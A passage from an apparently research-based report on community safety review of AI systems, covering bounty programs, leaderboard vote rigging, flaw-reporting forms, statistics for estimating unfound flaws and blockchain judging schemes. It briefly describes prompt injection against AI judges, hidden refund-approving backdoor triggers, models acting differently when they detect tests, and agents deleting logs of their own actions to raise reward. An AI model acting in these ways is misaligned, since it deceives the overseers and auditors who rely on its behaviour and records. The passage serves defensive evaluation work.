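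Some bounties closed in 2026 for reasons other than junk reports. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that had paid more than $1.5 million for flaws in open-source software since 2012, stopped taking submissions in the spring. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports HackerOne's explanation that AI was finding flaws faster than projects could fix them. Node.js, a volunteer project that had depended on the fund, then announced in *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* that it would stop paying rewards. It still accepts reports.

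Companies with more money have restricted who can submit reports and how many. In the public part of its restructured bounty, GitHub (2026) pays $10,000 for a critical flaw and $250 for a low-severity one. Invited researchers get $30,000 or more and $1,000, respectively. Researchers qualify for the invited group with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low ones. People without a sufficient record on HackerOne get up to four submissions to prove themselves. Apple capped the number of reports a person can have open (Ticong, *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*, 2026). Researchers at the firm Bynario complained that the new policy had held up their attempts to report dozens of vulnerabilities, according to TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* (2026).

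The bounty platforms now use AI to sort AI-written reports. HackerOne's system does the first classification, removes duplicates and helps to validate reports. Lee explains in *Navigating the AI Wave* that the company also routes each report to an analyst partly based on the reporter's record. Duplicates are especially common in open-source projects because many people run the same AI tools on the same public code. Bugcrowd says a person reviews every automated decision, and Elastic also leaves the final decision to people. None of these companies seems willing to let an AI system reject reports that could earn a bounty without human review, and the base-rate calculation suggests they are right.

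### Fake accounts, copies and attacks on the judge

Reviewers can also cheat, most simply by opening several accounts. Suppose two people find the same $1,000 flaw and the rules split the reward equally among everyone who reports it. Each should get $500, but if one of them reports it from three accounts, they collect three of the four shares, or $750. Paying only the first finder removes this incentive but encourages people to rush. Fake accounts also get around submission limits. If each account can submit four reports, someone who opens ten can submit 40.

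Copying is hard to prove. The nine people who submitted nearly identical attacks in the Arena may have shared a template, or they may all have read about the same technique. Organisers can reduce copying by keeping submissions secret until the deadline and recording when each one arrived. They can't easily detect a team that secretly pools its work, and may not want to detect one, because people who cooperate often find more.

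Collusion between a reviewer and an insider is more serious, because an insider who knows about an unfixed flaw could pass it to a friend and share the reward. The usual defence is to exclude insiders. The Center for AI Safety's *Competition Terms*, written for a question-writing contest that Scale AI sponsored, barred employees and current contractors of both organisations from winning. An employee could still tip off someone else.

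An AI judge is open to prompt injection because it reads text that a reviewer wrote. A report could contain hidden instructions to raise the severity or approve a payment. Elastic considers this the most likely attack on its system. Its main protection is that the AI can't contact anyone outside the company or pay out money. The AI can only leave its assessment as a note for a human. An organiser whose AI judge releases prizes automatically doesn't have this protection.

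A developer could also lower its own model's attack success rate by submitting attempts that are meant to fail. Doubling the number of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 in the Arena this way would have halved that model's rate. There is no sign that anybody did this, and the false names on the models make it harder, but slightly reworded copies of one feeble attempt would all have counted. Reporting the share of scenarios that somebody broke avoids the problem, because failed attempts can't lower it.

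### Rigged votes on public rankings

Researchers have studied manipulation most closely on Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by public voting. Voters see the models' names only after choosing, which is meant to prevent favouritism, but an answer's style can reveal which model wrote it. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) could identify the model behind an answer more than 95% of the time. In their simulations, an attacker who identified a favoured model this way and voted for it could change the ranking with roughly a thousand votes.

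An attacker doesn't even need to wait for the favourite to appear. The ranking gives each model a rating R, chosen to fit all the votes together, so that:

chance that model A beats model B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

An attacker may be able to move a favoured model up the rankings by voting in comparisons that don't include it, because a rival's rating falls when it loses to another model. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested this on about 1.7 million past votes in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*. A new model appears in only about 1% of comparisons, so voting only when it appears is slow. By voting strategically in every comparison, an attacker could raise a model's position with a few hundred votes.

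Both studies were simulations, and neither shows that a company has rigged the ranking. Huang and colleagues worked with Chatbot Arena's operators on defences such as logins, bot detection and limits on voting speed. These make rigging more expensive, but a developer with a commercial interest in first place could probably still pay for a thousand votes. Contests that count successful attacks on a model are harder to manipulate with fake accounts, because each account has to produce an attack that passes the judge.

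### Wrong answers in crowd-written tests

Honest contributors also make mistakes, and a payment rule can reward those mistakes. Humanity's Last Exam is a test of about 2,500 very hard academic questions. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI gathered them from nearly 1,000 contributors and offered $500,000 in prizes. In 2025, FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for science, examined the chemistry and biology questions and estimated that about 29% of the official answers conflicted with published research. A later review for the test's organisers estimated expert disagreement at about 18% for a similar set of questions. Some of the gap may come from how strictly each group defined an error, but even 18% is high for an answer key.

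Part of the cause is probably that the organisers accepted only questions that leading AI models got wrong. A model will nearly always be marked wrong on a question whose official answer is false. Contributors made about 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models got wrong. If 5% of the attempts had a false official answer and the models were marked wrong on all of them, 3,500 of the 13,000 questions, or 27%, would have been faulty. Human reviewers then had to remove the faulty questions, but their instructions didn't require them to verify an explanation in full if that would take more than five minutes.

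A safety review that pays for wrong or harmful answers has the same bias. Reviewers will submit cases where the model disagrees with them, and in some of those the model will be right. A specialist should therefore answer the question without seeing the model's answer or the reviewer's. Two specialists would be better for medical or legal advice, where a confident amateur can easily be mistaken.

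### Controls and the people they shut out

Most ways of reducing junk and cheating also make a review less open:

| Control | What it reduces | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A working demonstration with every finding | Speculative reports | Misses harms that are hard to produce on demand, such as a model that slowly encourages a delusion |
| A limit on submissions | Bulk reports | Delays productive reviewers, as Bynario says happened at Apple |
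| A fee for each submission | Reports with little chance of being valid | Deters people with little money |
| Identity checks | Fake accounts and the return of banned users | Excludes people who need to stay anonymous |
| Entry by invitation or past record | Most junk | Excludes unknown talent and most of the affected public |
| Secrecy until the deadline | Copying | Delays repairs and warnings |

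Requiring a demonstration seems to be the best of these for flaws that a program can check. The person who wants the reward has to do the work of checking, and the requirement works regardless of who they are or whether they used AI. Asking people to declare their use of AI has the weakest record, because honest reviewers gain nothing by answering and the others lie.

Submission fees are promising but easy to set badly. Immunefi's *Where 92% of Web3's Critical Bugs Are Reported* advertises them as a way to keep out spam. If the reward were $2,000, a $50 fee would make people lose money on average by submitting reports with less than a 2.5% chance of being valid. But a student in Lagos would find that fee much harder to afford than a professional in California would. Refunding the fee for honest mistakes would help, although someone would have to decide which mistakes were honest. Larger deposits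 that cheats forfeit raise the same problem.

For the customer-service agent, the organiser could let anyone enter and give each newcomer a few free submissions, with more after the first valid one. It could require a demonstration for reports of leaked data or improper refunds, and accept a written argument for harms that no program can confirm. It could check identity only when someone is due a payment. A person with ten accounts would then have trouble collecting ten rewards, while someone who only wants to report a flaw could remain anonymous.

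## Safety reports: what findings and their absence show

Once the judges have decided which findings are valid, the results go into two kinds of document. A flaw report describes a single flaw and how to reproduce it, for the people who can fix it. A safety report describes the whole review, including the searches that found nothing. A developer can fix one improper refund without knowing how many people looked for others, but a shop deciding whether to trust the agent needs to know that too.

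### Reporting one flaw

A competition tells its reviewers where to send their findings, but someone who finds a flaw outside one may not know where to report it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems that developers, security agencies and incident databases run or have proposed for reporting problems with AI, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know about the existing channels, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

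The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports, nine had a route to public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Reporters wanted short forms, while recipients wanted more detail. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, the reporter's location, and whether the reporter used a website, a programming interface or another company's product, but most forms asked only for the model's name. Only two forms asked whether the reporter had already made the flaw public, although recipients said this was critical for deciding what to handle first.

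FLARE-AI is an open-source form meant to work with the existing systems. It has four main stages:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last one stops the report, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal, and the form explains which authorities to contact.
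2. The other two answers determine which later questions appear. Six fields are compulsory, and the longest version has about 30.
3. The form produces a file that both people and software can read. The reporter can download it without leaving a copy on the server.
4. The reporter chooses the recipients, and FLARE-AI sends the same report to all of them. They can include several developers, security agencies and incident databases.

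The form's most useful feature for community review is probably that it can send one report to several recipients, because an attack on one model often works on others. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with their competitors. However, a reviewer can't use this feature if a nondisclosure agreement forbids telling anyone but the sponsor. Each extra recipient could also leak a working jailbreak, so a reporter might send the full attack only to developers whose models it affects and a general description to everyone else.

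Security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had found, and the designers fixed the parts that confused them. This is decent evidence that people can use the form, but future research still needs to test whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. The researchers came mostly from North America and Europe, so the form may suit reporters elsewhere less well.

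### Reporting on the whole review

A safety report should let a reader work out how hard people searched, where they searched and how the organiser counted the results. For the customer-service agent in the invented example, a summary might look like this:

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | One build of the agent, with its system prompt, order look-up and refund tool, unchanged for 30 days |
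| Access | Chat and a test inbox, with all filters on. No fine-tuning, model internals or company records |
| Scope | Leaks of customer data, refunds outside the shop's rules, and obedience to hidden instructions |
| Search | 160 people made 52,000 attempts in about 2,900 hours. Ten of them produced 24 of the 45 valid findings |
| Payments | $100,000 from the developer, split equally among the valid findings (about $2,222 each) |
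| Judging | An AI judge passed 140 of 1,000 findings, and people accepted 45 of those. People also checked 100 of the 860 rejected findings and found none valid |
| Results | 15 distinct flaws: 8 improper refunds, 4 data leaks and 3 hijacks through hidden instructions. An appendix gives the number of findings for each flaw and its success rate in 100 reruns |
| Not searched | Phone calls, conversations of more than 50 messages, languages other than English and Spanish, and the agent with its filters off |
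| Fixes and retests | 13 flaws fixed and 2 still open. The organiser reran the accepted attacks, and new variants of them, on the repaired version |

The list of what nobody tested is easy to leave out, and readers can't reconstruct it from the results. If the report lists no flaws in Indonesian, the agent may handle Indonesian well, or nobody may have tested it in that language. The entry on retests also matters because a slightly different attack may still exploit a flaw that the developer calls fixed.

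A safety result needs a denominator, meaning the number of tasks or attempts it is based on. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero and near-zero results that developers have published. An OpenAI figure came from repeated runs of a single task, while an Anthropic figure counted tasks, each with up to 30 tries. In a report on Google's Gemini, a challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 5 to 30 attempts, depending on the challenge. These results aren't comparable, even if all of them are 0%. Without a denominator and a rounding rule, "0%" doesn't show that there were no successes, since a developer that rounds to whole numbers would also report 4 successes in 1,000 attempts as 0%. The paper covers only a few selected early examples, so it doesn't show how common poor reporting is.

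People may confuse a safety report with three other things:

- A system card is the developer's own account of a model, usually published at release. It can cover training and internal tests that no outside reviewer saw, but the developer decides what to include.
- A leaderboard score reduces a set of tests to one number, so that people can compare models. It doesn't show which flaws a model has.
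- A certificate states that a system met some standard on a given date. It gives a yes or no, which hides how hard anyone looked.

A safety test can be good at catching common failures but likely to miss rare ones, so a certificate based on a clean result can be badly misleading. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000. On a published test of 313 prompts, this model would have a 73% chance of giving no harmful answers. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 3,000 prompts, and the largest test the paper reviewed had 2,100. If the model failed on one prompt in 100, 299 prompts would be enough.

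### How likely the next finding is to reveal a new flaw

Repeated findings give readers of a safety report some indication of how many flaws are left. The crowd has probably found most of what it can find if everyone keeps reporting the same flaws, but probably not if nearly every finding describes something new.

In the example, the 45 valid findings cover 15 distinct flaws. Nine of these flaws turned up once each, and the other six account for the remaining 36 findings. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next valid finding will describe a new flaw:

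flaws found exactly once ÷ valid findings = 9 ÷ 45 = 20%

This is reasonable because a finding picked at random from the 45 has a 9 in 45 chance of describing a flaw that none of the other 44 describe.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the method to fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. In a test of an image-processing library, 447 paths through the code had each come up only once after 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, so the next input had about a 7 in a million chance of revealing a new path. After 24 hours, the chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. The time since the last new path was a much worse guide, because it could change by a factor of 10,000 within minutes.

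The 20% in the example doesn't measure how many flaws remain or how serious they are. It would be the same whether one unfound flaw accounted for a fifth of future findings or 200 unfound flaws accounted for a thousandth each.

The estimate is also very uncertain with only 45 findings. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a guarantee for N independent samples. With 95% confidence, the error is no larger than:

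1 ÷ N + 2.42 × √(ln 80 ÷ N)

For 45 findings, this comes to 78 percentage points, so the true chance could be anything from 0 to 98%. Guaranteeing an error of at most five points would take over 10,000 findings. The guarantee has to cover the worst case, however. If three of the flaws turned up exactly twice, a common approximation gives a narrower but still wide range of about 4% to 36%.

Findings from a crowd aren't independent samples either. Suppose 20 of the 36 repeat findings came from one team that submitted the same trick under several names. Without them, the estimate would be 9 ÷ 25, or 36%. Paying only the first finder can cause the opposite error, because people who know a flaw has already been reported won't bother to report it, and common flaws then look rare.

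People also change their approach as they learn. Böhme's fuzzer also adjusted its approach during the test. Ten minutes in, a forecast predicted that it would reach 71.7% of program statements by the 15th minute, but it reached 83.3%. The number of flaws found in a competition could jump in a similar way if someone discovers a technique that exposes a new group of flaws.

### How many flaws remain

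Capture–recapture estimates the total number of flaws directly. Ecologists use it to count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

In the review, the organiser could divide the reviewers into two groups that work separately. Suppose that one finds 12 flaws and the other finds nine, with six in common. The second group found half of the first group's flaws, so it presumably found about half of all the flaws. Its nine flaws would then imply a total of 18:

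12 × 9 ÷ 6 = 18

Together the groups found 15, which leaves three unfound. A standard correction for small samples lowers the total from 18 to 17.6. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) uses the same correction to check links within a computer-verified proof.

Software engineers have long applied capture–recapture to code inspections, and researchers later extended it to crowds of software testers. *Crowdtesting* (2018) describes a rule that treats successive batches of reports as separate catches and ends the test when the estimated total number of bugs equals the number already found. Such a rule could save a sponsor money, but if the estimate is too low, a safety review would end with some flaws still undiscovered.

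The simple formula assumes that the two groups search independently, that every flaw is equally easy to find, that the system doesn't change, and that the judges can correctly tell when two findings describe the same flaw. A crowd usually breaks at least the first two assumptions.

The formula can greatly underestimate the total when some flaws are much harder to find than others. Suppose an agent has ten easy flaws, each of which a group has an 80% chance of finding, and 100 hard flaws with a 2% chance each. On average, each group will find about ten flaws, and the two groups will have about 6.4 in common. The formula then estimates a total of about 16, but there are 110. The groups' findings overlap because both found the easy flaws, and this overlap is very little evidence about the number of hard ones.

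Shared knowledge also makes the estimate too low. If both groups have read about the same published jailbreaks, they will find many of the same flaws. But if the organiser assigns one group to test refunds and the other to look for data leaks, the groups may have only one flaw in common, and the estimate rises to 12 × 9 ÷ 1 = 108.

*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) lists several statistical models that allow for some bugs being harder to find than others, including one that also allows for differences between testers. However, no model can recover information about a flaw that nobody had any chance of finding.

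Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used capture–recapture to estimate how many AI agent actions were missing from all of several incomplete logs. The true number was known, so the estimates could be checked. In the main experiment, the 95% confidence interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, although another 23 runs failed integrity checks. The method can therefore work well under suitable conditions.

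It did much worse in some simulations. In one, Theodoro made the logs lose about a fifth more of the actions that one of the records could never show. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time, yet it was barely wider than before, and nothing in the output signalled a problem. A community review faces the same danger if the flaws one group tends to miss are also hard for the other group to find.

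Matching caused errors too. In one set of tests, the interval contained the true number about 95% of the time when exact identifiers linked records of the same action, but only 40% of the time when Theodoro matched records by what the action did. Judges who compare two improper refunds have no exact identifier, so their decisions about duplicates could change the estimate considerably. Invalid findings also distort the estimate. If one group found all of an agent's 18 flaws and the other submitted 12 findings, only nine of them real, the formula would give 18 × 12 ÷ 9 = 24 flaws.

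Groups that use the same AI model to search are unlikely to be independent. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how one family of models both wrote and audited a set of instructions for AI agents. An audit that found no defects showed that the instructions were consistent by that family's standards, but not that they were correct. In a separate test with planted defects, models from three other companies missed different defects and together found all of them. An organiser could therefore ask the two groups to use different models.

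Another way to estimate the total relies on rare findings instead of two groups. Böhme uses a formula called Chao1, which puts the number of unfound flaws at:

(n − 1) ÷ n × f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)

Here n is the number of findings, f₁ is the number of flaws found once and f₂ is the number found twice. With 45 findings, nine flaws found once and three found twice, the result is about 13. Capture–recapture gave three for the same review. The higher estimate is more plausible because six flaws accounted for 36 of the 45 findings and were clearly easier to find than the rest. But it is not precise, since Chao1 would have given about 40 if only one flaw had been found twice.

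Planting known flaws would provide a more direct check. If reviewers found six of ten planted flaws, they may also have found about 60% of the real ones, so finding 15 real flaws would imply a total of about 25. This works only if the planted flaws are as hard to find as the real ones, which is difficult to arrange. The organiser should probably publish all three estimates, and how many times each flaw was found, so that readers can see how much the estimated total depends on the method.

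### When every attempt fails

Capture–recapture and Good–Turing need at least some findings to work with. If there are none, the rule of three gives a limit on the success rate. Suppose every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately:

p = 3 ÷ n

If 520 attempts all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 0.6%. Medical researchers use the same calculation for side effects that didn't appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, how many patients they studied and for how long. Similar questions apply to an AI review. A thousand failed attempts that repeat the same weak trick give the same numerical limit as a thousand good ones,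 but are much less reassuring.

The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for patients of different ages, but each subgroup has fewer observations, so its limit is weaker. If only 60 of 52,000 attempts on the customer-service agent are in Spanish, and all 60 fail, the limit for Spanish is 5%.

In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, nobody got Claude Opus 4.5 to produce 24 of the 37 harmful behaviours. If each of the 24 received the average of about 324 attempts, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 0.9% on its success rate per attempt.

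This limit may be too low. Dziemian and colleagues don't appear to report how many attempts each behaviour received, and contestants may have neglected some behaviours. A behaviour with only 30 attempts would have a limit of 10%. Checking 37 behaviours also makes it more likely that at least one had no successes by luck. To be 95% confident that the limits hold for all 37 at once, one would need to replace the 3 in the formula with about 6.6, which raises the limit from 0.9% to 2%.

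More importantly, the limit applies only to attempts like the contestants'. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed attacks that had beaten Claude Sonnet 4.5, more than 10% worked on Opus, compared with 0.5% of the contestants' own attempts on Opus. These successes may all have involved behaviours that someone had already produced, so they don't prove that any of the 24 could be produced. But they show that the success rate for one set of attempts is weak evidence about the rate for another.

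Because the contest generally counted only concealed attacks, Opus may also have openly taken some of the 24 harmful actions.

The rule of three can also help check the judges. In the example, people examined 100 of the 860 findings that the AI judge had rejected, and none was valid. Up to about 3% of the rejected findings, or about 26, could still be valid. The real number in the example is five, but the organiser cannot tell this from the sample.

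### Flaws that outside testers may never see

All of these methods extrapolate from what reviewers tried. They say almost nothing about flaws that no reviewer could have triggered, noticed or recognised.

Some flaws are visible only from inside the company. In SecureBio's November 2026 tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, the filters hid how rarely an early variant of the model refused dangerous requests on its own. A million failed attacks on the filtered version would have put a very low upper limit on the attack success rate without revealing that weakness.

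Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that testing finished models misses flaws that arise elsewhere in a system's life, from the decision to build it to its retirement. For instance, the developer of the customer-service agent might keep old customers' data in backups after a shop has cancelled its contract, and no conversation with the agent would reveal this. Their case is conceptual and includes no experiments, but the examples are easy to believe.

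Hidden triggers are even harder to find. Suppose a dishonest engineer trains the agent to approve any refund when a message contains a particular code of eight letters and digits. There are about 2.8 trillion such codes, so 52,000 random guesses would have about a 1-in-54-million chance of including the right one. If they all failed, the rule of three would correctly put the success rate for random guesses below 0.006%, but the engineer, who knows the code, would succeed every time. Access to the model's internals might help find the trigger.

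Some harms develop too slowly for a competition to detect. Majumdar and colleagues distinguish a system's immediate outputs from its longer-term effects, such as changes in how people behave or work. Customers might come to trust the agent so much that they stop checking what it tells them about their legal rights. Each answer could look acceptable to a reviewer, and the damage might take a year to appear. A system's behaviour can also drift after release as its data and surroundings change. A 30-day review can't measure these effects, so someone has to keep monitoring the system after release and give users a way to report harm. A form like FLARE-AI would be useful for those reports.

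A model might also behave differently when it detects a test. If the customer-service agent recognised 95% of test conversations and behaved perfectly in those, a true failure rate of 2% would look like 0.1%. More attempts would reduce the estimate's margin of error but wouldn't correct this bias.

The Arena offers a little evidence that a test's setting affects its results. Attacks succeeded 4.82% of the time in scenarios with simulated tools but 2.51% in coding scenarios, which Dziemian and colleagues built from real transcripts. They suggest that the real transcripts may have looked more like the material in the models' safety training. If so, an artificial test could make a model look less safe than it is, whereas the usual worry is that it makes a model look safer. But the coding tasks also differed in other ways, and the result doesn't show that any model knew it was in a test. Most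 models also ran with extended reasoning off, so they produced little text in which they might have remarked on being tested.

Comparing the agent's behaviour in the review with its behaviour in a sample of real conversations could reveal this problem. That requires the developer's logs, which outside reviewers don't normally have and which contain customers' private data. The logs may also be incomplete. Theodoro cites a study in which AI agents deleted records of their own actions, sometimes without being told to, when doing so raised their reward. A hired auditor would therefore need a record that the agent can't edit, such as the payment provider's list of refunds.

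## Who controls the review and who answers for it

Blockchain projects promise records that nobody can secretly edit and a review that no single company controls. How far a scheme achieves the second depends on which parts of the review it hands over. The review has at least five parts: searching for flaws, judging findings, paying for them, publishing results and making the rules.

| | Searching | Judging | Payment | Publication | Rules |
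|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's Arena | Anyone | The organiser's programs and AI judges | The organiser, with sponsors' money | The organiser, which shares attacks selectively | The organiser, with sponsors' advice |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's private bounties | Vetted people | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Public institutes' own tests | Staff or invited testers | The institute | The government | The institute, within agreements with developers | The institute |
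| Code4rena, before it closed | Anyone who registered | A judge, after comments from both sides | The platform, with the sponsor's money | The platform | The platform |
| Hats Finance | Anyone | A committee that the sponsor appoints | A smart contract, on the committee's decision | The platform and the sponsor | The sponsor and the platform |
| TRUST, as proposed | Nobody, since it checks material it receives | Programs, AI models and people who put down deposits | A smart contract | A blockchain, which records verdicts | Token holders |
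| PeerBench, as built | Contributors who write tests | Other participants | Mostly still a proposal | A central server | Whoever runs the server |

Most of these schemes let outsiders search for flaws but open up little else. Hats also put payment into a smart contract, but the sponsor's committee still decided who got paid. Public institutes are as centralised as companies, but they answer to a government instead of a developer, which makes them useful for particular jobs, such as ruling on appeals in Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest.

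Judging and publication seem the most important functions to take away from the developer, because a sponsor that controls the verdict and the report as well as the money can hide a flaw. A sponsor that controls only the money can still delay a reward.

### Escrow, deposits, votes and appeals

Suppose the developer of the customer-service agent in the invented example wanted to run its $100,000 review on a blockchain. A typical design would have these steps:

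1. The developer sends the $100,000 to a smart contract, which holds it in escrow. The developer can't take it back until the review ends.
2. Reviewers submit their findings, with a hash to prove when each one existed.
3. People who want to judge findings lock up a deposit, called a stake. The contract picks a panel from among them at random.
4. The judges vote in secret and reveal their votes after the deadline, so that nobody can copy the majority.
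5. The losing side has a few days to appeal to a larger panel or a named arbitrator.
6. The contract pays the successful reviewers and returns the judges' deposits, except those of judges who broke the rules. Taking a deposit is known as slashing.

With escrow, a reviewer no longer has to trust the sponsor to have the money. But a smart contract can't determine whether a $5 refund for late delivery broke the shop's rules. Somebody has to enter that judgment, and whoever does so effectively controls the payment.

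Deposits deter cheating only if cheats are likely enough to lose them. If a judge has staked $1,000 and someone offers $300 to reject a valid finding, a judge who accepts loses money on average only if the chance of losing the stake is above 30%. Somebody also has to decide whether the judge cheated, and most designs avoid that decision by treating disagreement with the majority as cheating.

### What TRUST would decentralise

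*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a full system of this kind. The system checks a model's written reasoning rather than searching for flaws, because a model can reach the right answer by bad logic. In one of the paper's examples, a model gives a patient the correct stroke-risk score after confusing the patient's age with his weight.

Software first splits the reasoning into small steps. Programs check the calculations, language models check ordinary steps, and human experts check the difficult ones. People with larger stakes are more likely to join a panel, and their votes count for more. A step passes if judges with at least 66% of the panel's stake approve it. The judges receive 70% of the fees, a treasury receives 15%, people who stake tokens receive 10%, and an insurance fund receives 5%.

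A judge who votes with the consensus earns a reward, and one who votes against it may lose part of the deposit. In the paper's example, the reward is 6 units and the penalty is 8, with up to a 50% chance that the penalty applies. An honest judge who is wrong 30% of the time would earn at least this much per step on average:

0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 8 = 3

Someone who always votes against the consensus would lose up to 4 units per step. Huang and colleagues use such figures to prove that, over a day's work, honest judges almost certainly profit and malicious ones almost certainly lose money.

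However, the proof assumes that the consensus is correct. An expert who correctly sees a danger that everyone else missed would receive the same penalty as a cheat. This is a serious weakness in a safety review, where the most valuable judge may be the only one on the panel who knows the relevant law or speaks the relevant language.

The paper's figures for human judges also cause trouble. It assumes that honest people are right 70% of the time and that up to 10% of people are malicious. At that limit, only 63% of votes are correct on average (0.9 × 0.7), which is less than the 66% that a sound step needs to pass. If the judges have equal stakes and vote independently, bigger panels do worse:

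| Human judges on the panel | Chance that a sound step passes |
|---|---|
| 3 | 69% |
| 9 | 56% |
| 99 | 26% |

Huang and colleagues say that accuracy improves exponentially with the size of the panel. That may hold for language models, which they assume are wrong only 5% of the time, but not for these human reviewers. The whole system could still work on mathematics, because Huang and colleagues expect humans to judge only 5% to 10% of the steps, and a piece of reasoning can pass even if a few steps fail. A review of demeaning jokes or dangerous medical advice would depend much more on people.

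Splitting up the material so that each judge sees only a fragment protects the developer's secrets, but the harm in a conversation often depends on the whole conversation. The paper acknowledges that judges may miss errors spanning several fragments.

The experiments are much smaller than the design. An earlier version, *TRUST* (2025), used 200 samples of annotated reasoning, with some votes flipped to simulate dishonest judges. With no votes flipped, the system was right 72.4% of the time, against 68.7% for a simple majority vote among language models. With 20% of votes flipped, the figures were 63.4% and 61.4%. *TRUST* says its advantage grows as corruption increases, but its results show the lead shrinking from 3.7 percentage points to 2.0.

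In a separate test, 15 doctoral students checked the reasoning on ten school-level maths problems. Combining them with programs and language models scored 0.89 on a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms, compared with 0.77 for people alone. This is mildly encouraging evidence for mixed panels. None of these experiments appears to have put anyone's own money at risk, so they don't show whether deposits deter cheating.

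### PeerBench and its central server

Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, propose a community-run exam for AI models and have put a prototype called PeerBench online. Contributors write secret tests and run them on the registered models. Other participants rate each test from −1 to 2, and better tests count for more in a model's score. Tests become public once retired, so anyone can look for mistakes.

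A central server still runs much of the review. It checks identities, assigns reviewers, updates reputations, publishes the leaderboards and can act against misconduct. Its operator could favour one developer, although the published logs and hashes would make some kinds of favouritism easier to detect.

The paper describes deposits and slashing as part of the setup, but later presents them as part of an "ideal workflow". It is a position paper and reports no experiment on whether they work. It also asks other researchers to analyse the incentives.

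Two details of the design favour people who are already established. A test's weight is:

0.7 × quality + 0.3 × the contributor's reputation ÷ 100, with the reputation term before weighting capped at 2

A test that reviewers rate 0 therefore still gets a weight of 0.6 if its author has a reputation of 200 or more. A newcomer with no reputation needs a rating of nearly 1 to match that. Reviewers build a reputation by agreeing with the final consensus, and they can see one another's ratings of the same test. A lazy reviewer could gain reputation by waiting and copying the others, which TRUST's secret votes would prevent.

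### Vote buying and large holders

The case for blockchain review is that no company can delete an awkward verdict or refuse to pay for it. This protection is valuable, but it mostly applies after people have reached a verdict, and someone may have bought the verdict itself.

In 2015, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described a bribe that could cost the briber nothing. It works against schemes that pay people for voting with the majority. Using TRUST's example figures, suppose a developer wants a panel to reject a valid finding. It publicly promises 11 units to any judge who votes for rejection and ends up on the losing side. If each losing vote carries the largest expected penalty, the judges face these payments:

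| | The panel accepts the finding | The panel rejects the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Vote to accept, which is correct | 6 | −4 |
| Vote to reject, without the bribe | −4 | 6 |
| Vote to reject, with the bribe | 7 | 6 |

With the bribe on offer, a judge earns more by voting to reject the finding, however the others vote. If every judge does so, the panel rejects the finding and the developer owes nothing, because the bribe pays only judges who vote to reject and are outvoted.

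Choosing judges at random doesn't prevent bribery, because a public offer reaches whoever the contract selects. Secret voting doesn't help much either, since the briber can pay after the votes become public. Appeals to a fresh panel would help, as would judges who refuse bribes on principle. Bribery is also harder because the briber has to convince judges that it would pay. Even so, although the scheme is promoted as not relying on anyone's honesty, it may depend on it heavily.

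When votes are weighted by stake, a rich participant may be able to control a panel without bribing anyone. Suppose one judge has staked 1,000 tokens and eight others have staked 50 each. The first judge holds 71% of the panel's 1,400 tokens and can pass anything alone. Huang and colleagues recognise that wealth could concentrate power and propose a cap on stakes, but a holder could get around it by splitting the tokens among several accounts. Identity checks would make that harder, though someone would have to carry them out and decide whom to admit.

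Token holders would also vote on TRUST's rules. The paper warns that wealthy holders could capture this vote too, and suggests several other voting systems for future use. A safety verdict on a frontier model could be worth billions of dollars to its developer, so a market in votes is a poor way to decide it unless the deposits are enormous.

### The end of Hats's hosted service and Code4rena

The smart-contract industry offers some evidence on how long such institutions last. According to ChainCatcher, when Hats Finance announced the end of its hosted service, it said running a centralised website and servers was no longer sustainable and that it had no plan for a new legal or operating structure. MEXC's *HATS Token Faces Wind-Down as Hats.finance Phases Out Custodial Services* adds that security budgets had lagged behind the growth of blockchain finance, and that better tools and reusable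 code had reduced demand.

The underlying contracts stayed on the blockchain, controlled by a group that votes with tokens, so in that sense the decentralised part of Hats continued after the company-like part ended. But anyone who wanted to withdraw money through the website had to apply by 17 December 2025, wait seven days and complete the withdrawal within the next seven. Even if nobody can switch off a contract, it is of little use to a reviewer who needs a website to find the rules, submit a report and argue with the committee.

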